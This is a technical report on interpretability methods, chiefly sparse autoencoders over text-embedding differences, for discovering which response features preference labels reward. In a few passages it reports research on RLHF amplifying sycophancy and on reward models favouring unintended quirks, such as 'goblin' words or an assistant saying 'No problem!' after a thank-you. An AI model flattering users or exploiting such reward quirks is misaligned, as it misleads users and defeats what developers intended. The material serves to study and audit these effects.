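# Finding what preference labels reward with sparse autoencoders and text embeddings

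## What preference labels are and three ways to ask what they reward

A preference dataset records choices between AI responses. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response a judge chose. Developers use these pairs to train chat assistants, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Several large preference datasets are public, but most of them don't include reasons for the choices. Researchers have therefore built methods that infer likely reasons by searching for response features that correlate with being chosen.

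This report uses one pair of responses as an example throughout. A user wanted ideas for stylish and elegant outfits for a formal event. One response recommended timeless pieces, beginning with a black tuxedo, a white shirt and a bow tie. The annotator preferred it to the other response, which put sustainability first, even for formal events, and suggested renting an outfit or looking in thrift shops.

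The label does not record why the annotator chose one response over the other. The annotator may dislike environmental advice, may have found it irrelevant to a request for garments, or may have thought the tuxedo answer was better written. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) print this pair in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and suspect that sustainability was irrelevant to the request. They print two more pairs in which the response about the environment lost. In one, the user wanted help building a website, so irrelevance is a natural explanation. In the other, the user asked what drives the growth of remote work, and the losing response did answer the question by naming environmental concerns as a driver. The reason is therefore still uncertain, even with three pairs that have the same outcome.

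### How pairs are made and what they train

An annotator, an ordinary user or a researcher writes the prompt, and a language model produces the responses. The model draws each next word at random from the words it rates as likely, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are.

The tuxedo pair comes from Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Its annotators picked one response from four at a time, so the pair shows only two of the four responses the annotator saw. Unusually, annotators also explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. In other datasets, the judges may be visitors to a public website who vote between two chatbots, Reddit users whose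 upvotes rank two human comments, or AI models. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback, and that outsiders do not know the balance of the two used for the latest models. He also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", because the chosen response only beat the alternatives shown, and all the responses may be wrong. Judges work under time pressure and may read their instructions differently, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

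The usual next step is to train a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model that outputs a single number, a score $r$, for a response. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the tuxedo answer scores 2 and the sustainability answer scores 1, the model gives the tuxedo answer a $\sigma(1)$, or about 73 percent, chance of being chosen. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then tunes the assistant to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods, such as direct preference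 optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

A pattern in the labels can reach the model without anyone intending it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, though its result applies to any trait. In an idealised version of training, each response's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward score and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 20 percent of a model's responses to some prompt show a trait, and the trait adds 0.5 to the score while nothing else affects it. The share rises to 29 percent with $\beta = 1$ and to 53 percent with $\beta = 3$. A small bias in the reward can thus make a trait much more common, provided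 the starting model shows it at least sometimes. Optimisation amplifies the bias but does not create it. When people's choices train the reward, the paper traces the bias back to the labels.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of the later part of this route, where a reward becomes a habit. The word "goblin" became 175 percent more frequent in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses, but use of the words also spread to responses without it. OpenAI does not say that preference pairs trained this reward, so the case is not evidence about how labels become a reward.

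### Measurable and expressed preferences

To find out what the labels reward, it helps to separate the stages that produced the data. Movva and colleagues write the probability of an entry as a product:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \underbrace{\Pr(p)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ now stand for the two responses rather than their scores, and $y$ is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. The prompt distribution describes what people ask, the response distribution describes which pairs of answers the models produce, and the label distribution describes how judges choose between them.

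A measurable preference is a feature that differs between paired responses, so the labels could reveal a preference about it. It depends on the response distribution, and a researcher can study it before anyone labels the pairs. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the label. If both responses in every pair share a trait, the labels can't reveal a preference about that trait, however strongly the judges feel about it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular consolation, religious users still have to choose a response, and their choices will reflect length, warmth or some other difference between the responses.

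The same researchers tested how much this matters. For a set of everyday prompts, they drew four responses at a time from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15 percent of these sets of four contained even one response that leaned towards traditional values. They then built preference datasets in which an AI judge always picked the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. This fixed what the labels were supposed to reward, so the researchers could vary the responses. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples hardly moved towards the value, and the judge preferred their answers to the original model's only about half the time. When the researchers instead had one model write four responses with diverse values in a single output, that figure rose to around 70 to 90 percent. The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, and it agreed with hand labels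 78 to 86 percent of the time. Because it was used for both in every condition, its errors do not easily explain the difference.

A large difference in quality between responses can hide a preference in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal from the data but nothing subtle about truthfulness.

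Responses can also differ in ways that don't matter to the judges. On the voting website LMArena, Movva and colleagues could reliably describe 22 features on which responses differed, but only 7 of them predicted the votes.

### Three approaches to one pair

In the oldest approach, researchers guess which attributes might matter, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user, measure them in every response, and run a regression of the labels on them. Sharma and colleagues found this way that people tend to prefer responses matching the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. For the outfit pair, a hand-picked list would record which answer is longer but no difference in agreement, since the user voiced no opinion. It would include sustainability only if somebody had thought to add it, and few people would for a request about evening wear.

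The regression here is almost always a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and passes the sum through the sigmoid. Suppose the weights, which are invented for this example, are 0.4 for every hundred extra words and 0.8 for agreeing with the user when the other response does not. A response that is a hundred words longer, with no difference in agreement, then wins with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60 percent. If the longer response is also the only one that agrees with the user, the sum is 1.2 and the probability is 77 percent. A reward model uses the same equation but replaces the weighted sum with the difference between the scores a large network gives the two responses. This makes it more accurate, but it doesn't have a readable weight for each feature.

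Another approach is to show a language model the two outfit answers, tell it which one won, and ask for a rule that would explain the choice. It might propose "choose the response that answers the request directly" or "avoid moralising". Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) collects such principles over many pairs, groups similar ones and tests how well they fit the labels. This approach doesn't require a list of attributes in advance, but the model is given the outcome before it proposes a rule, and it can easily produce a fluent explanation of one choice even if the rule doesn't hold for the next thousand. The method also leaves out measurable preferences, since it looks only for rules that explain choices.

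*What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF) leaves the labels out at first. It converts every response into numbers, subtracts one response's numbers from the other's in each pair, and uses a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find differences that recur across the dataset. A language model then names each recurring difference from examples. In Community Alignment, one of these features is an emphasis on sustainability, and the outfit pair is an instance of it. After the features are named, a logistic regression uses the labels to estimate whether responses with the feature win more or less often. This method doesn't require anyone to suspect sustainability beforehand or a language model to rationalise the annotator's choice.

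The numbers come from a text embedding, a fixed-length list that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. If embeddings had just three numbers, the tuxedo answer might get (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), an answer about evening gowns (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and the sustainability answer (0.7, 0.6, 0.3). The two fashion answers are close together. The embedding difference between the tuxedo and sustainability answers is (0.2, −0.5, 0). It suits the search for measurable preferences because whatever the two answers have in common, such as being in English and about clothes, largely cancels out. The embeddings in WIMHF have 1,536 numbers, and a person cannot tell what any of them means, so WIMHF needs the SAE.

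The approaches can be combined. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model give reasons for choosing between options, condenses those reasons into named dimensions, and then fits each dimension as a direction in embedding space.

### Coverage, interpretability and false discoveries

The usual measure for comparing how well such methods predict is the AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, suppose a judge chose response A in two pairs and response B in two others. A predictor gave A chances of 0.8 and 0.4 in the first two pairs, and 0.6 and 0.3 in the other two. The A-case has the higher number in three of the four possible comparisons between an A-case and a B-case (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A perfect score of 1 is out of reach for preference data because judges disagree with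 each other and sometimes choose carelessly. The reward models that Movva and colleagues trained as a practical ceiling averaged 0.766 over five datasets.

Coverage is the share of this predictable signal that a method's features account for. If a reward model reaches an AUC of 0.76 and a list of features reaches 0.63, the list covers half of the reward model's gain over guessing, which scores 0.5. In a looser sense, coverage also includes whether the list contains the patterns a developer would most want to know about, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

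A feature is interpretable if a reader can use its description to tell which of two responses shows it more, and if that description matches what the feature responds to in the data. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because a language model can give a feature a clear and plausible name that is wrong. Hand-picked attributes mostly avoid this problem because people choose the names before measuring the attributes. Reward models don't come with descriptions of what they reward.

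False discoveries are reported preferences that the judges do not have. Some arise by chance. A researcher who tests 32 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect one or two to pass. Others come from spurious features, which predict the label even though the judges valued something else. Sustainability in the outfit pair may be a spurious feature, if the annotator disliked the answer because it named no outfit. More data reduces chance errors but does not remove a spurious feature, and a reward model trained on the same labels can learn the spurious association.

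## Learning features from the differences between responses

Without using the labels, WIMHF's first step turns a set of preference pairs into a table with one row per pair and one column for each of 32 learned features. Most entries are zero because the responses in a typical pair differ on only about four features.

### Preparing the pairs

Movva and colleagues begin by removing prompts that have an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions. On those prompts, judges may choose mainly by correctness, which a text embedding is unlikely to capture. Two solutions that differ only in the last line, one right and one wrong, would get almost the same embedding. They use GPT-4.1-mini to classify the pairs and keep doubtful ones. (The paper's appendix says this step removes pairs marked "subjective", apparently a slip for "objective".) Because of this filter, WIMHF can't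 show how strongly judges reward correct code or sound arithmetic.

The researchers also drop empty entries, non-English text, and the fewer than 1 percent of conversations longer than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They keep a Reddit pair only if the preferred comment has at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, because upvotes compare two comments only indirectly. They also limit each forum to 1,000 examples, since the features could otherwise mostly reflect the habits of one large forum.

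Next they swap responses A and B at random to avoid position bias. Preference datasets often store the chosen response first. Without the swap, every label in such a dataset would be 1, and the later regression would have no variation to predict. The average embedding difference would also point from rejected responses towards chosen ones, which would bring label information into a step that shouldn't use it. After random swapping, the average difference is close to zero.

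When a judge declares a tie, WIMHF still uses the pair to train the SAE, because it shows how two responses can differ, but leaves it out of the regression, because it contains no choice to explain. In PRISM, a dataset whose annotators ranked the responses of four models at each turn, WIMHF counts only the pair of best and worst responses as a choice and treats the other pairs as ties.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small then converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and subtracting one embedding from the other gives the embedding difference $e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$. Movva and colleagues left out the prompt because including it improved predictions very little on average. Subtraction loses information, since many different pairs of texts could have the same difference, but predictions of the label got worse when they used the two embeddings side by side instead. A linear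 model given both embeddings could learn to subtract one from the other, so it probably did worse because it had twice as many weights to estimate from the same noisy labels.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through an intermediate stage. In a sparse autoencoder, that stage is a list of features of which only a few may be nonzero at once. WIMHF takes its design largely from HypotheSAEs, the method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built to find text features that predict some outcome. Applied to an embedding difference, the equations are

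$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(e_\Delta - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{keep-largest}(u), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e_\Delta - \hat{e}_\Delta \rVert^2 .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 32 rows of 1,536 weights. Multiplying a row by the embedding difference, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one number in $u$. The middle step keeps the largest numbers in $u$ and sets the rest to zero, which gives the activations $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has 32 columns, each of which is a direction in the embedding space. The network rebuilds the input by adding up the columns of the active features, each scaled by its activation. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Together the two matrices hold 98,304 weights, which is very small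 for a neural network.

Training starts from rough values and changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. HypotheSAEs processes 512 texts at a time and stops when the error on held-out texts has not improved for five passes through the data. The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. They become meaningful because the network can use only about four of them for each pair, so it reduces the error most by reserving features for differences that recur across thousands of pairs rather than those that occur once.

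The keep-largest step in HypotheSAEs retains exactly $K$ activations for every text. WIMHF uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of pairs, for an average of $K$ per pair. With $K=4$ and a batch of 512 pairs, the network computes 16,384 activations and keeps the 2,048 largest. A pair whose responses differ in many ways might keep eight, and a pair of near-duplicates might keep none. After training, a learned threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so a pair's features no longer depend on which other pairs are in the batch.

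WIMHF also keeps negative activations, whereas HypotheSAEs replaces them with zero using a function called ReLU. ReLU suits single texts, where a trait is either present or absent. But a difference between responses has three possible states: A shows the trait more, B shows it more, or neither shows it. With ReLU, zero could mean that the trait is stronger in B or missing from both responses. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU learned redundant pairs of features, one for a concept in A and another for the same concept in B. Randomly swapping the responses makes this almost inevitable, because every concept then appears in both directions about equally often.

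They therefore removed ReLU and let activations keep their sign. A positive activation means that response A shows the feature more, and a negative one means that B does. The activations kept must then be the largest in absolute value, since otherwise strongly negative ones would be dropped. The paper doesn't state this rule explicitly, but it cites a closely related design called AbsTopK.

The last modification is a nested loss, named Matryoshka after the Russian dolls:

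$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_8 + \mathcal{L}_{32},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_q$ is the reconstruction error when only the first $q$ features may contribute. The first eight features count in both terms, so they have to do a reasonable job alone, and training pushes the broadest differences into them. The other 24 can then capture finer ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* tested the idea inside a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that it costs some reconstruction accuracy. The same post reports only small effects on interpretability: features in the first groups were slightly easier to interpret than those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and features in the later groups slightly harder. For WIMHF the main attraction is that one network supplies both coarse and fine features, which makes the exact number of features less critical.

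If a feature is never selected, it doesn't affect the error, so training never improves it. HypotheSAEs counts a feature as dead after 256 steps without being selected, and adds a small extra loss that trains dead features to predict what the active ones failed to rebuild. Movva and colleagues give WIMHF's full loss as $\mathcal{L}_8 + \mathcal{L}_{32}$, which has no such term.

### The outfit pair worked by hand

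In the invented three-number embeddings used earlier for the outfit answers, the difference between the tuxedo answer, A, and the sustainability answer, B, is (0.2, −0.5, 0). The difference between the tuxedo answer and the evening gown answer is (0, −0.1, 0). Suppose a trained SAE has four features, no offsets, and the same direction for encoding and decoding each feature. The feature names below are also invented, because a real SAE has only numbered columns at this stage.

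| Feature | Direction | Activation, tuxedo minus sustainability | Activation, tuxedo minus evening gown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sustainability | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| 2. Where to shop | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| 3. Bulleted list | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Formal tone | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.12 | 0 |

The first activation is 0.2 × (−0.6) + (−0.5) × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = −0.52. It is negative because the sustainability answer is response B.

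With a budget of one activation per pair on average, BatchTopK keeps the two largest of the eight numbers by absolute size. Those are −0.52 and −0.14, both from the first pair. The decoder rebuilds that pair as

$$-0.52\,(-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) \;-\; 0.14\,(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0) = (0.2,\ -0.5,\ 0),$$

which is exact. The second pair keeps nothing, and the network rebuilds it as zeros, with a squared error of only 0.01. A rule that kept exactly one activation for every pair would have given the second pair a sustainability activation of −0.08, although neither the tuxedo answer nor the gown answer mentions the environment.

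The same example shows how the nested loss orders features. Suppose its first term is the squared error with feature 1 alone, and its second is the squared error with all four features. With sustainability as feature 1, the first pair is rebuilt as (0.312, −0.416, 0), and the first term is 0.0196. If "where to shop" were feature 1 instead, the first term would be 0.2704. Training therefore moves sustainability into the first position.

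ReLU would set both negative activations to zero, leaving only "formal tone". The reconstruction would then miss 95 percent of the difference, measured by squared length. To describe this pair properly, the network would need a fifth feature pointing in the opposite direction from feature 1. Without ReLU, swapping the two responses changes −0.52 to 0.52.

### How many features to learn

WIMHF uses the same settings for all seven datasets it studies, with 32 features, of which about four are active per pair. This is very small for an SAE. SAEs used to interpret a language model's internals learn tens of thousands of features or more because they have to represent anything the model might read or write, while two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways.

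HypotheSAEs shows how much the right SAE size depends on the texts. Its settings range from 32 features with 4 active, for a small set of Wikipedia articles, to 4,096 with 32 active, for 114,000 excerpts of speeches in the US Congress. Movva, Peng and colleagues use restaurant reviews to explain the effects of changing the total and active feature counts. An SAE with 16 features in total might learn a single one for any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 might learn separate features for high and low prices. This effect, called feature splitting, gives more precise features, but also more near-duplicates and more features that nobody can interpret. Allowing eight active features per review instead of four makes room for minor traits such as the number of exclamation marks.

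HypotheSAEs selects, from several autoencoder sizes, the one whose features best predict the outcome on held-out data. WIMHF selects its settings without labels, favoring those that give many features with reliable descriptions and little repetition. Movva and colleagues advise using more total features for datasets with more varied prompts, and more active features per pair for long responses, which can differ in more ways at once.

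They tested totals of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. Averaged over the seven datasets, the share of features that were both distinct and reliably described fell from 39.3 percent at 32 features to 29.2 percent at 128. Predictions of the labels did not improve. They conclude that the extra features are largely redundant, but by their percentages the number of usable features rose from about 13 to about 37. On Community Alignment, the number of non-redundant features rose from 24 to 72.

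The larger SAE finds about three times as many distinct differences, but the additional ones don't help predict choices. That is a good reason to prefer 32 features for a short list that explains most votes, but a weaker reason to prefer them for an audit. A feature that appears in one pair out of 500 can hardly change the AUC, however strongly judges react to it, and an auditor may need to find a rare kind of harmful answer. Movva and colleagues say the choice is a judgment call.

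### What the sparse autoencoder adds over simpler methods

Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with two other ways of reducing 1,536 numbers to 32, naming and testing the features from all three by the same procedure. The simplest alternative is to keep the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most across pairs. The other is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. Fidelity is the correlation between a feature's activations and a language model's judgments based on the feature's description, and a feature is high-fidelity if this correlation is statistically significant.

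| Method | Mean fidelity | High-fidelity features, of 32 | High-fidelity and non-redundant, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding dimensions with the highest variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The figure of 18 features out of 32, or 56 percent, conflicts with the sweep, which gave 39.3 percent for what seems to be the same quantity, with the same number of features and the same seven datasets. Movva and colleagues do not explain the difference. The methods can still be compared, because the three rows come from one experiment, but neither figure is safe to quote as the method's yield. Both the sweep and this comparison were added after the October 2025 preprint.

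A small example shows why principal components are hard to name. Suppose responses differ only in sustainability and bulleted lists, equally often and by the same amount, but never in both within one pair. The data then vary equally in every direction of the plane that these two differences span, so instead of "sustainability" and "lists", PCA could equally well return two mixtures, "more sustainability and more lists" and "more sustainability and fewer lists". An SAE limited to one active feature per pair can reconstruct every difference exactly with the two plain features, whereas the mixtures would require two active features. The limit therefore favours directions that occur by themselves in the data, which are easier to describe.

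The test may also favor the SAE somewhat. WIMHF measures fidelity on pairs where the feature's activation is not zero. An SAE feature is nonzero only on the roughly one pair in eight where it is strongest. A principal component or an embedding dimension is nonzero on practically every pair, including many where it is close to zero and a judge could see no difference. If WIMHF used the same sampling rule for all three methods, the alternatives faced a harder test. Keeping only the largest eighth of each component's values would separate the benefit of learning better directions from the benefit of ignoring small values.

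PCA can still be useful when nobody needs to name the directions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies it to the embedding differences between preferred and rejected responses, and treats the resulting perpendicular directions as distinct aspects of preference. The paper's Decomposed Reward Models are meant to capture varied tastes from ordinary comparisons, without having annotators rate each aspect separately.

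### From scientific abstracts to preference pairs

SAEs became popular for interpreting the internal activations of language models. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train them on text embeddings instead, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with the same OpenAI model that WIMHF uses. Their three main SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, or two, four and six times the length of the embedding.

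They used so many features because an embedding has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so each concept is spread over many dimensions and each dimension contributes to many concepts. A larger set of features, with few active at a time, might separate the concepts. The features they found included scientific topics and qualities of the writing, such as humour or criticism of a theory. They could match a broad feature in a smaller SAE to the narrower features it split into in a larger one. Descriptions of features also predicted activations better for smaller SAEs with fewer active features, probably because broad features are easier to describe.

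WIMHF's SAE learns only 32 features from 1,536-dimensional embeddings, so it doesn't fit that original rationale and can't recover every concept in the embeddings. The case for using it depends on the sparsity argument above and on the evidence that the features are readable.

O'Neill and colleagues wanted to improve search. A user could shift a query towards or away from a concept by changing a feature's activation and decoding the result. HypotheSAEs used the same kind of network to explain outcomes, such as which features of a review predict its star rating or which features of a speech predict the speaker's party. One of its datasets closely resembles preference data. The news site Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article, and the task was to predict which of two headlines drew more clicks.

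For those headline pairs, HypotheSAEs encoded each headline separately and then subtracted the activations. WIMHF subtracts the embeddings first and encodes the result. The order matters because keeping only the largest activations is not a linear operation. If an SAE encoded the tuxedo and sustainability answers separately, many of the activations it kept could represent what the answers share, such as clothing and formal events, and these would cancel in the subtraction. A shared trait could also be just strong enough to be kept for one answer but not the other, and the subtraction would then show a large difference where there was hardly any. When the SAE encodes the difference directly, all the activations it keeps represent contrasts. The drawback is that the resulting features can't be used to describe a single response.

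SAEs may also lose predictive information when trained on small datasets. Movva, Peng and colleagues measured how much of this information remains after each stage of HypotheSAEs. On the reviews and speeches, the SAE's activations predicted the outcome about as well as the original embeddings. On the headlines, going from embeddings to activations lowered AUC by 0.08, and a larger SAE did not help. They suspect that about 14,000 headlines were too few to train an SAE well.

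HypotheSAEs selects the features that best predict the outcome and then describes only those. WIMHF describes all 32 features first, so it can also report measurable preferences that have no effect on the choice.

### Using a language model's internal activations

An SAE can take in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token, instead of an embedding. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to analyse text. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and a ready-made SAE from the company Goodfire converts the hidden states at every token into 65,536 features. The researchers keep each feature's highest activation in the document. They use these features to describe the documents, whoever or whatever wrote them, rather than to study the reader model.

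Features from an existing SAE are attractive for preference data because nobody has to train an SAE on each dataset, and most of the features already have descriptions. They can also capture patterns in the writing, such as repetition, as well as its topic, and judges often react to such patterns. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed loops, while the SAE features returned a text that repeated itself.

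The approach also has drawbacks. A 70-billion-parameter model has to process every response, which takes far more computation than a small embedding model. Because only each feature's highest activation is kept, a response that mentions organic cotton once could score as high on that feature as one that discusses it throughout. Testing 65,536 candidate features risks false discoveries. If none of them mattered, more than 3,000 would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. And a ready-made SAE may lack the features that matter most. About 4,000 of Goodfire's features had no description available, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the company removed many features related to harmful content. Such a gap could hide the main result on LMArena, where several of the strongest preferences that WIMHF found concern refusals and unsafe answers. Jiang and colleagues did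 not try to predict preference labels, so it remains unknown how the two kinds of features compare on that task.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use hidden states to predict preferences. They run an ordinary language model over a prompt and response and take the hidden state at the last token. They convert it into features with existing SAEs, then score each feature by how much more often it is active on chosen responses than on rejected ones. A feature active on 30 percent of chosen responses and 12 percent of rejected ones would score 0.18. They select the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones, measure how far each hidden state points in those 256 directions, and train a small network to turn the measurements into a reward score.

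In tests with about 1,000 labelled training examples, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models compared on a truthfulness dataset, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets. It trained less than 1 percent as many parameters as they did. These results show that SAE directions contain a usable preference signal when labels are scarce. But SparseRM explains less about the labels than WIMHF does. It uses the labels to select features, so it can't reveal differences that judges were indifferent to. Its final network also mixes the 256 measurements, so no single weight shows how much a feature counts.

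### Explaining a dataset and explaining a model

A reward model can reward different things from the labels it was trained on. It may miss a weak pattern in the data, exaggerate a strong one, or keep associations from its earlier training on general text. Researchers therefore have to examine the model itself to find out what it rewards, and SAEs can help with this too.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the SAE into the reward model. They train it on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3, using about a billion tokens of general web text and only the last token of each sentence, where the hidden state should summarise more than a single word. They then remove the model's later layers, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs, together with one weight per feature. The reward is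 a plain weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

so anyone can see which features raised or lowered the score of a given response. They call the design SARM.

The model performed well while remaining readable. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features contribute to performance. They could also adjust the model by hand. Increasing the weight of one safety-related feature raised the rewards for safe answers to risky questions and left other rewards almost unchanged.

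The feature descriptions deserve more caution. The feature that Zhang, Shi and colleagues present as "ethical considerations" is also active on a stock closing line inviting further questions. The feature for derogatory and offensive language is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. The first may be a feature for polite sign-offs with too grand a name, and the second a feature for shady advice with too narrow a name. The layers below the frozen encoder also keep changing during reward training, so a feature may no longer mean what it did when the SAE first learned it. The researchers partly avoid this problem by naming the features after training.

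A smaller experiment shows that a preference model can reward something its annotators didn't plausibly intend. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature inside a trained preference model that became active on "No problem!" after a "Thank you". Adding this exchange to the correct answer that Paris is the capital of France raised the reward considerably. Annotators may well have liked polite conversations, but they are unlikely to have wanted an assistant to thank itself. WIMHF could not have detected this because it doesn't analyze a trained preference model. It could at most have shown that politeness was associated with preferred responses in the data.

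Conversely, if SARM had a negative weight on environmental advice, a developer would know how SARM scores such advice, but not whether the penalty came from the 80,000 labels, the web text, or an accident of training. A developer needs to examine the pairs and labels when deciding whether to use a dataset, and the finished reward model before tuning an assistant against it.

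## Naming the features and testing the names

After training, a feature is only a numbered column of activations. WIMHF uses one language model to describe the column in a phrase, such as "refuses user's request" for a feature on LMArena, and a second to check how well the phrase predicts the activations. Neither model receives the judges' choices.

### From a column to a phrase

For each feature, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs at random from the top 5 percent of its activations. They give GPT-5 the prompt and both responses from each pair, and it writes a short phrase describing what distinguishes response A from response B.

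The five pairs come from the top 5 percent of activations, which are strongly positive, so response A shows the feature in every pair. The instructions call for a concrete attribute that a single response could have, described from A's side. If every B discusses the environment and no A does, the right phrase is "does not discuss the environment". This is why WIMHF's lists contain odd entries such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking". The responses are randomly swapped, so food can end up at either the positive or the negative end of a feature by chance.

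The instructions also tell the model that the two responses differ along a single axis, although about four features are active in a typical pair. The model therefore has to find what the five pairs have in common, and a trait unrelated to the feature can fit all five by chance. If fifty unrelated traits each favour A or B at random, each has a 1 in 32 chance of favouring A in all five pairs, so one or two of them probably will. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeat the procedure with five different draws of examples and keep whichever of the five candidate phrases scores best on other pairs.

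The choice of examples also affects how specific the phrase is, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly often share something narrower than the feature itself. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, Movva, Peng and colleagues found that sampling from the top tenth of activations could produce "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responded to European leaders in general, so they widened the range to the top fifth. In the guide to their HypotheSAEs software, which uses the ten strongest texts by default, they similarly advise users whose phrases are too specific to sample from a wider range.

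They tested other choices on 100 features learned from restaurant reviews. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a phrase applies to most of the strongly activating texts and few of the weakly activating ones. Compared with generating three candidates, generating one lowered F1 by 0.04, and generating five raised it by only 0.01. Ten example texts were slightly worse than twenty, and fifty were no better than twenty. Listing each text with its numerical activation lowered F1 by 0.06 compared with showing a strong group and a weak group. These results come from GPT-4o, and newer models may respond differently.

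### The fidelity test

To score a candidate phrase, GPT-5-mini reads 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active. It marks a pair +1 if the phrase fits response A more, −1 if it fits B more, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the Pearson correlation between these marks $a_i$ and the activations $z_i$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}},$$

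where a bar denotes an average. The result is 1 if marks and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with three candidate phrases for one feature and four pairs instead of 300. The second pair is the outfit pair, with the activation of −0.52 worked out earlier.

| Pair | Activation | Marks for "emphasizes sustainability" | Marks for "suggests renting or second-hand shopping" | Marks for "lectures the reader" |
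|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 (outfits) | −0.52 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.32 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Fidelity** | | **0.97** | **0.84** | **0.21** |

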